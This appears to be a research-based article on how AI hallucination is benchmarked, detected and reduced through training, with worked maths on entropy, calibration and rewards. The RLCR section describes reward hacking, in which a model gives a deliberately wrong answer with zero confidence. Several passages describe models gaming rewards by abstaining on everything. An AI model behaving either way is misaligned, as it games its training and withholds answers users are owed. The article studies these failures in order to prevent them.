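AA-Omniscience tests only what a model can recall, while Google's FACTS suite covers more kinds of factual error. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the suite's four parts: Parametric tests recall, Search tests answers found with a search tool, Grounding tests answers based on a supplied document, and Multimodal tests answers about images. The headline FACTS Score is the plain average of the four accuracies, so a model that recalls facts well but misreads documents can tie with one that does the opposite. The developers recommend looking at the four results separately.

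*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a long answer follows the user's request while staying within a document in the prompt. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks, describes a set of 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Three models from different companies judge first whether an answer is eligible, meaning that it deals with the request, and then whether the document supports it. Without the first check, a model could score well by copying one sentence from the document.

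Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard based on a narrower test of faithfulness. Models summarise articles, and a trained model called HHEM checks the summaries for statements that the articles don't support. The leaderboard has run since 2023, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Vectara has since replaced the articles because the best models' scores had bunched together. According to *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, Plushcap's summary of the announcement, the new set has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and includes texts on law, medicine and finance.

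Stanford HAI lists hallucination rates between 1.8% and 5.4% for the top 15 models on Vectara's test, and between 22% and 94% for 26 models on AA-Omniscience. It notes that the two scales are not directly comparable. The rates differ partly because Vectara divides by all summaries, while AA-Omniscience divides by only the responses that were not correct. When AA-Omniscience launched, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions (81% of the 61% it did not answer correctly).

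The tasks also require different abilities. To summarise an article, a model only needs to restate what the article says. To handle an AA-Omniscience question, such as naming the Arkansas county in a 1963 court case, it must either have learned the fact in training or recognise that it hasn't. Qwen3-8B, a small model that can store far fewer facts than a large one, made Vectara's top 15 with a hallucination rate of 4.8%. No model from OpenAI or Anthropic did, although Vectara had said the new test would challenge models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking alone doesn't explain why, but large models have more outside knowledge to add to a summary, and a faithfulness test counts such additions as errors even if they are true.

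The DeepSeek model is therefore no contradiction. It usually reported a page correctly and usually guessed when it had no page and didn't know the answer. A shop whose agent always receives the right policy page should care mostly about the first result. If searches sometimes come back empty, both matter. (Researchers have also built tests for longer work, such as HalluHard, for conversations with web search, and AgentHallu, for faults in multi-step tasks.)

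Results from different years may not be comparable, even on the same leaderboard. Stanford HAI reports that the top models on Vectara's leaderboard had hallucination rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the previous year's edition, and it attributes the rise since then to a different set of models. It also says the test articles come from the CNN/Daily Mail news collection, which doesn't match the new set of articles. The new articles are harder, which probably explains much of the rise.

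### Why an answer key cannot find the cause

Checking answers against an answer key shows whether an agent was wrong, but not whether it invented the error or copied it from a source. Suppose two support agents each answer 100 questions about a shop's policies and each gets 10 wrong. The first agent copied all ten errors accurately from outdated pages. The second had correct pages and misreported them. Both score 90% for truth, but on a test of faithfulness to the source pages, the first scores 100% and the second 90%.

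The tester has to save the pages the agent retrieved and grade every answer twice, once against those pages and once against a key confirmed by whoever owns the policy. Comparing the two grades separates faithful errors from hallucinations and reveals lucky guesses. This is impossible if the software discarded the pages after answering.

A benchmark's answer key needs source governance too. Artificial Analysis corrected faulty questions for version 1.1, so some models may previously have lost points for true answers. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that the recall part of FACTS uses Wikipedia as its standard of truth, and that Google's own model led the company's benchmark.

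When agents produce whole documents, a test's ability to catch hallucinations depends heavily on what the grader can see. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by Artificial Analysis, the models that grade by checklist receive the finished document without the files it cites. They are told to judge whether citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail one merely because they can't open the source, so a convincing but invented page reference could pass. Version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA, the company's test of 120 legal tasks, is stricter. Its graders compare each piece of work with the task's documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion.

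### Mistakes by the grader

Few teams can afford to have people grade thousands of answers, so models do most of it. Their mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's summaries contain an unsupported claim. A detector catches 90% of those and also flags 3% of the clean ones by mistake. (These rates are made up for the example.) It will flag

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%

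of the summaries, more than twice the true figure, and well over half of the flagged summaries will be fine. A difference of a point or two between models near the top of a leaderboard could then come from the detector. If people have checked a sample and estimated the detector's two rates, the tester can recover the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

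Here that is (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 2%.

Tamber and colleagues cite the limitations of current hallucination detectors as a reason for their newer work. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) addresses the shortage of reliable answer keys by testing 29 models on Monperrus's own life, which he knows better than anyone. The best models he tried as judges reached an F1 score of 0.93 at spotting the hallucinations he had already identified. F1 combines the share of real hallucinations that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect. A shop can use the same method, since its staff know its policies as well as Monperrus knows his life.

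Some disagreements come from the grading rules themselves. Jackson and colleagues told their grader to mark "100.2 million" correct when the key is "100 million", but to mark "28.1 million" only partially correct when the key is 28, because it is more detailed than the key. Two careful people, or two models, could grade the second answer differently. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. Artificial Analysis replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August 2026, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It reported that this last update, which changed the graders of several tests at once, slightly raised scores on its overall index and left the rankings largely unchanged (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anyone tracking an agent over time should regrade the old answers whenever the grader changes.

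### Questions that leak into training

If the test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data, the model can reproduce the answers, and its score will overstate how well it answers new questions. Benchmark makers therefore hold questions back. Artificial Analysis published 10% of the original AA-Omniscience questions and dropped all the published ones from version 1.1. The FACTS Grounding set has 860 public and 859 private examples, and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, runs the evaluations so that developers don't see the private examples.

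Holding questions back also helps detect leaks, because a model that has trained on the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience launched, the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This shows that the two sets are about equally hard, so a gap that opens up later would suggest that a model had trained on the public questions. It doesn't show that developers avoid training on them, since they had only just come out.

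A company testing its own agent has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If engineers adjust the instructions until the agent passes a list of questions, passing that list no longer predicts how the agent will do on other questions. They need a second list that they don't look at until the end.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the shop's agent answers 300 test questions without a single fabricated claim. If the true rate of fabrication is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is

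(1 − p)^300

which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A perfect result therefore still allows, at 95% confidence, a true rate of about 1%. For other numbers of trials, a good approximation is to divide 3 by the number. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

An acceptance test fixes the pass mark in advance. To accept an agent only with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%, the shop can use any of these plans:

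| Errors allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The shop has to choose one plan before it starts. If it runs 299 trials, finds an error and keeps trying again with new questions until a run comes out clean, it will eventually accept almost any agent. The shortest plan also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 trials. Longer plans cost more to run but reject fewer good agents.

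The arithmetic assumes independent trials, and people easily break that assumption. Ten rewordings of the refund question will tend to succeed or fail together. If the 300 trials are 30 questions asked ten times each, the shop may learn little more than it would from 30 trials, and 30 trials with no fabrications are still consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The questions should also resemble what customers ask, so a random sample from past conversations is better than a list written by the engineers. The sample should include questions that the shop's pages don't answer, because an agent is more likely to guess at those.

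Chance also affects the leaderboards. Given Claude Fable 5.1's mix of right and wrong answers, an index based on 3,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the model's two-point gap with Claude Opus 5.5 could be due to chance. The margin on the comparison may be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions. Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on a sample of models and found very little variation, but every run used the same questions, so they didn't measure how much the scores would change with a different set.

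Whether a 1% rate of invented answers is acceptable depends on the harm they do and the number of questions. At that rate, a shop that answers 10,000 refund questions a month would give about 100 customers an invented answer. The shop might accept that rate for questions about opening hours but not for refunds, and test the two separately. It should also set a minimum share of questions that the agent must answer correctly, because an agent that declines everything would pass every plan in the table.

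## Estimating whether the model knows the answer

A business can use a test set to measure how often its agent makes things up, but not to predict which future answers will be invented. For that, the software needs to score each question or answer as it comes up. It can do this by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, by reading the model's internal numbers as it writes, or by asking the model how likely it is to be right.

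### Asking the same question ten times

Software picks each word of a model's answer partly at random. If the training text stated a fact often, the model will usually give the same answer on every attempt, whereas guesses tend to vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses this difference to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which the paper calls confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, although the instructions were identical.

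Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "14 days" and "you have two weeks" mean the same thing. The method therefore compares meanings:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second model makes this judgement (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments).
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, p(c), and from those shares the semantic entropy:

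H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The original version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The simpler version shown here only counts answers, so it also works with commercial models that don't provide their probabilities, and it performed about as well.

Suppose the shop's agent answers the refund question from memory ten times. If eight answers are "14 days", one is "21 days" and one is "30 days", then

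H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

If the ten answers split into groups of 4, 3 and 3, the entropy H is about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. If all ten answers are "30 days", they form one group with a share of 1, and because ln 1 = 0, H is 0 even if the shop doesn't give 30 days.

The score is for the question as a whole, so in the first case it is 0.64 whether the agent sends the customer "14 days" or "21 days". The agent can avoid this problem by sending the answer from the largest group.

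Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.70 for P(True), a method in which the model is given its own alternative answers and asked whether the main one is true. These models are several generations old, and Farquhar and colleagues noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller now.

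The grouping step can go wrong. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The second model treated these as different meanings, so the detector flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. The researchers split these texts into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

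All this multiplies the computation needed for an answer. Yarin Gal, the senior author, called it "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, according to the University of Oxford. The two-attempt check that Kalai and colleagues used in their scoring experiment is similar but needs less computation. Repeated sampling is harder with agents because some actions, such as issuing a refund, shouldn't be repeated just to see whether the results agree. The software can instead hold the tool outputs fixed and sample only the final answer, but the score then reflects only uncertainty about how to interpret those outputs, not about which tool to call.

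### Reading the model's activations

To produce each word, a model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model is making something up. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. The simplest kind computes

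p = σ(w·h + b)

h is the list of activations at one of the model's last layers, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. Because the model computes h anyway, running the probe takes almost no extra compute.

The training data is the expensive part. Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers full of specific details, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark each detail as supported or not. These labels contain some mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

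The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for probes trained together with adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model. Adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend penalising such changes during training.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
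| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' lead is clearest on long answers, for which Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the simple probe scored 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 scored by a basic measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words.

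The results on medicine and mathematics suggest that probes can work on subjects they weren't trained on. In contrast, a classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on activations did noticeably worse on sets of questions it wasn't trained on. The training data may explain the difference, since Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 examples on many topics. Their probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than those trained on long text.

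Probes also work on text from other models. In tests across five models, a probe's score usually dropped by only 0.02 to 0.04 when it was applied to text written by a model other than the one it was built on. A company that uses a commercial model can't see its activations, but it could run the answers through an open model with a probe attached. This would probably work less well if the commercial model is much larger than the open one, because all the probes did worse on the larger models' text.

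When set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details, the best probes catch about 70% of the invented ones in long text. In an answer with 50 details, five of them invented, such a probe would flag three or four invented details and four or five genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also had the software stop and reply "I don't know" whenever the score rose too high during a short factual answer. This meaningfully reduced hallucinations only when it also lost about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for production. It can also miss errors in which every detail is real but the connection between them is false, such as a real judge credited with another judge's ruling.

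Other research looks for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that makes it reply that it lacks the information. When a question mentions a well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a pattern of activity for "known entities" suppresses that circuit and the model answers. The model declines to answer when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" pattern, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

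The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. Recognising a name therefore does not reliably show that the model knows the fact in question. An agent might decline to guess the refund period of an unfamiliar shop but invent one for a famous chain.

This explains how some hallucinations arise, but it isn't a detector with a measured success rate. The full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes its findings as existence proofs. The method traces a simplified replacement for the model, and it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites separate work that found directions in activations corresponding to "I know this entity" and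 "I don't know this entity", so Anthropic's work isn't the only evidence for the idea.

### Asking for a probability

The easiest way to estimate whether a model knows the answer is to add a line to the prompt asking how likely its answer is to be correct. This works with any model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a famous book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

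They graded the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

The last column of the table gives the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This score depends only on the model's accuracy, not on any ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

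| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' stated probabilities were clearly informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were no more useful than a constant probability, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were worse than a constant, mainly because that model was far too confident on the spatial and book questions.

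ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking options at random and stating 25% each time. That is a strange bar. A model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% is perfectly calibrated, yet it fails. Measured against the last column instead, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite falls far short. The comparison with people rests on a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and a customer who asks about refunds doesn't offer four options.

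A model can also be well calibrated even though its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an error of zero, although its right and wrong answers get identical scores. A shop can't use those scores to decide which answers to hold back.

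Small models are much worse at judging their own confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and some replies gave no confidence value that software could read.

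The information may still exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in models' activations, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that determines stated confidence. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend very little on its best internal evidence, though developers can try to narrow this gap through training.

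### Turning a score into a decision

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it outputs. The software therefore needs a confidence cut-off. If the confidence is a calibrated probability, the shop can use the scoring rule's threshold, L/(1 + L), which is 75% when the penalty L is 3.

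An entropy of 0.64 is not by itself a probability that the answer is correct, and a stated 75% isn't a reliable one if the model is right only 55% of the time when it states that. In both cases the shop can grade the answers to a few hundred past questions, sort them by score and find a cut-off that keeps only a sufficiently accurate group. When an answer doesn't meet the cut-off, the agent might run a search or pass the question to a member of staff, which is often more useful to the customer than "I don't know".

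A long answer may contain nine good claims and one bad one, so declining the whole thing is wasteful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful claims instead, and choose the cut-off by a statistical method called conformal prediction. To aim for answers that are free of false claims 90% of the time, a shop with 99 graded past answers would proceed as follows:

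1. Split each answer into atomic claims and score every claim.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims, along with anything else that scores as low.
3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below it.

If the next question comes from the same mix as the first 99, the cut-off required for it is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th. With n past answers and a permitted failure rate of α, the shop takes the cut-off ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The scores can come from any method, and the only harm from a bad one is that more true claims are removed. In the main experiments, the score was the number of times a claim reappeared in five further samples from GPT-4.

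In short biographies by GPT-4, this raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, but removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by roughly 15 points. These figures are rough because Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers in each set by hand.

The guarantee holds only on average over all questions. A shop could meet its 90% target with near-perfect answers about opening hours and poor ones about refunds. "Factual" means only that a claim follows from whatever reference the graders used. If they grade the past answers against an outdated policy page, the method will reliably produce answers that agree with that page.

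It also assumes exchangeability, which means the new questions and answers must be similar enough to the graded ones that shuffling them all together would make no difference. A shop breaks this assumption if it changes its model, or if it sets the cut-off in summer and then receives many questions about Christmas gifts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* by setting cut-offs on claims from GPT-4 and applying them to answers from other models. Factuality could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the graded set brought factuality back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

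This method counts an empty answer as factual because it contains no false claims, so a strict target can look like a success while customers receive nothing. Rehman (2026) found the same trade-off in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, which studied agents that decide when to search again. With both GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B, stricter targets led to better-supported answers, but also to fewer surviving claims and more empty replies. Deleting claims can also remove a step from an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to form a coherent argument.

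### Errors the model repeats every time

Suppose the agent retrieves the shop's outdated page and answers from it. All ten samples will probably be "30 days", giving an entropy of 0. If asked how likely the answer is to be correct, the model will probably give a high figure, which is reasonable as a judgement about what the page says. A misconception that the model learned from thousands of web pages produces the same pattern. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their claims, and Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

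Probes may do slightly better on learned falsehoods, because their training labels come from web searches and so label as wrong some errors that the model makes consistently. But a probe's only input is the model's activations, so it can't distinguish a familiar falsehood from a familiar fact if the model processes both in the same way.

Conformal filtering can't fix this weakness in the score. A false claim that appears in every sample gets the top score, so the only cut-off that removes it also removes every true claim. If many of the graded answers contain such claims, the shop will have to choose between loosening its target and sending many empty replies.

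These scores may reveal one fault in the sources, a conflict between pages. If a search of the shop's document store returns both the current page and the outdated one, the samples may split between 14 and 30 days, and the high entropy would give someone a reason to check the pages. If the search returns only the outdated page, the scores will look fine, and finding the error will require evidence from outside both the model and that page.

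## Training a model to abstain or state its confidence

The scores in the previous section come from a finished model, and the shop's software has to handle them. A developer can also train the model itself to reply "I don't know" or give a realistic confidence figure by default, either by showing it examples of this behaviour or by rewarding the behaviour when it occurs. With both methods, the right reply depends on what that particular model has learned. For example, "I don't know" is a good answer to a question about Adam Kalai's birthday only if the model hasn't learned the date.

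### Early training by example

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blamed hallucination on ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers whether or not it knows the facts in them. They first had the model answer every training question. They then added "I am sure" to the examples it answered correctly and "I am unsure" to the rest, and trained the model on these labelled examples.

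The R-Tuning paper tested its method on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and scored how well each model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning usually did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the results on unfamiliar subjects were uneven. On one set of factual questions, the score rose from 64 to 77 for the largest model but fell from 78 to 75 for the middle one.

Later versions train the model to reply "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. The developer sets these labels before training, so they can become outdated as training changes what the model can answer.

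### Different rewards for errors and abstentions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and the developer's software rewards them. Many recent methods use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

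*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the shop's agent answers the refund question four times from memory, and three answers are wrong and one is "I don't know". A reward that only separates correct answers from everything else gives all four −1, so training changes nothing. Under TruthRL the average is −0.75. The abstention scores above that and the wrong answers below it, so training makes abstention more likely. If the other three answers had been right, the average would have been 0.75 and training would have made abstention less likely.

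Abstaining scores above the group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Answering and abstaining therefore break even at a 50% chance of being right, as on a test that deducts one point per error.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG's test questions when the model was given retrieved documents.

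| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Their version of R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward for correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Rewarding only correctness produced the most correct answers and almost no abstentions. TruthRL was about four points less accurate but made half as many errors. Without documents, it reduced Llama's average error rate across four sets of questions from 53.1% to 20.5%, while accuracy fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The model was also fairly good at choosing when to abstain. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, it declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

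A developer can adjust the model's caution through the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, errors on CRAG fell to 15.8%, but right answers fell to 50.5%. They prefer 0 because it gives the highest score for accuracy minus errors, which is unsurprising because that score also counts an abstention as 0. A shop that must honour every wrong promise its model makes might well choose 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. A moderate reward reduced performance less in larger models than in smaller ones.

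The method works only if the model already abstains sometimes. If all four answers about refunds are wrong, they all get −1 and training has no abstention to reinforce. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a similar problem with its own reward. When every sampled response is an answer, the part of the reward meant to discourage guessing is the same for all of them and cancels out. The paper's reinforcement learning results varied too much between three training runs to show whether its method worked, though it doesn't attribute that variation to the cancellation.

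Training can also make a model abstain too often. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a small model trained with a simpler algorithm abstained on every training question. The paper's proposed method, GracefulRL, avoided this. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from about 79% to about 9%, while the success rate fell by only about 3 percentage points.

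### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with a probability that the answer is correct. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and use this formula:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. The squared term is the Brier score, which the previous section used to grade finished models.

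Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states q = 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, so on average it earns

0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36

If the model states q = 1, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20. Understating its confidence also lowers the average reward, to 0.27 at q = 0.3. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 in all three cases, so training would not favor one stated confidence over another.

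For an answer with a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under RLCR, reporting confidence honestly therefore doesn't conflict with accuracy.

The formula needs both parts. If the developer used only the Brier score, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Under RLCR, the deliberate error earns 0 and the honest answer averages 0.36. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for other scoring rules with a limited penalty, but the common logarithmic rule's penalty has no limit. With that rule, an honest 60% earns about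 −0.07 on average, so the deliberate error, which still earns 0, is again the better choice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can occur in practice even when a reward combines accuracy and calibration.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table compares the original model with one trained using RLCR and one trained with rewards only for correctness. Calibration error is the expected calibration error from the previous section, so 0.37 means stated confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average.

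| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other subjects the error was still 21 points, which is too large for an organization to use the model's stated confidence without checking it against answers the organization has graded itself.

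A model can have a low calibration error even if it states the same confidence for every answer, so the researchers also measured AUROC. It rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests. The stated confidence therefore helps somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is still often higher for a wrong answer than for a right one.

RLCR doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers by itself. The model trained with it was wrong on about 38% of the HotpotQA questions, slightly more than the one trained only for correctness. RLCR helps when software uses the model's stated confidence to hold back doubtful answers or start another search.

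Models that state nearly 100% confidence every time are hard to train this way because they rarely produce a lower figure for the reward to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes first training the model on examples with confidence figures spread across the whole range. Damani and colleagues tried a different form of preliminary training, using 500 worked examples, before training on mathematics. It improved calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it.

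### Checking long answers against web pages

TruthRL and RLCR need to know whether an answer is correct, which is easy for a date and hard for a biography. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a binary retrieval-augmented reward instead. Software retrieves passages related to the answer from web pages collected in advance, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with them. The reward is

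- r = 1 if the second model finds no contradiction
- r = 0 if it finds any.

One wrong date in a long biography therefore costs the entire reward. "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1, as much as a correct answer, so a model could get full marks by never telling anyone anything. To prevent this, the training objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

r − β × KL

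The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that shift. In one comparison, a β of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, and tripling it solved the problem.

Chen and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on requests people had typed into chatbots. For the larger model, the share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of short questions it answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. On PopQA, one of the short-question sets, it declined to answer 55% of the questions, but the share it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training had not erased the facts.

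Its biographies became much shorter, with an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0. Nearly all of the lost claims were false, since the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. An all-or-nothing reward also did less damage to ordinary writing than one based on the percentage of supported claims. The percentage reward led the model to add irrelevant truths or stick to vague ones, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward the score was 53.9. (Chen and colleagues stopped training if any test of general skills dropped by more than 10%, so they partly built in this result.)

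The second model checks only for contradictions with the retrieved passages, so an invented detail that none of them mentions doesn't lower the reward. The passages also have to be reliable. If one is out of date, a correct answer that contradicts it gets a reward of 0, and training makes that answer less likely.

### Answers lost along with the errors

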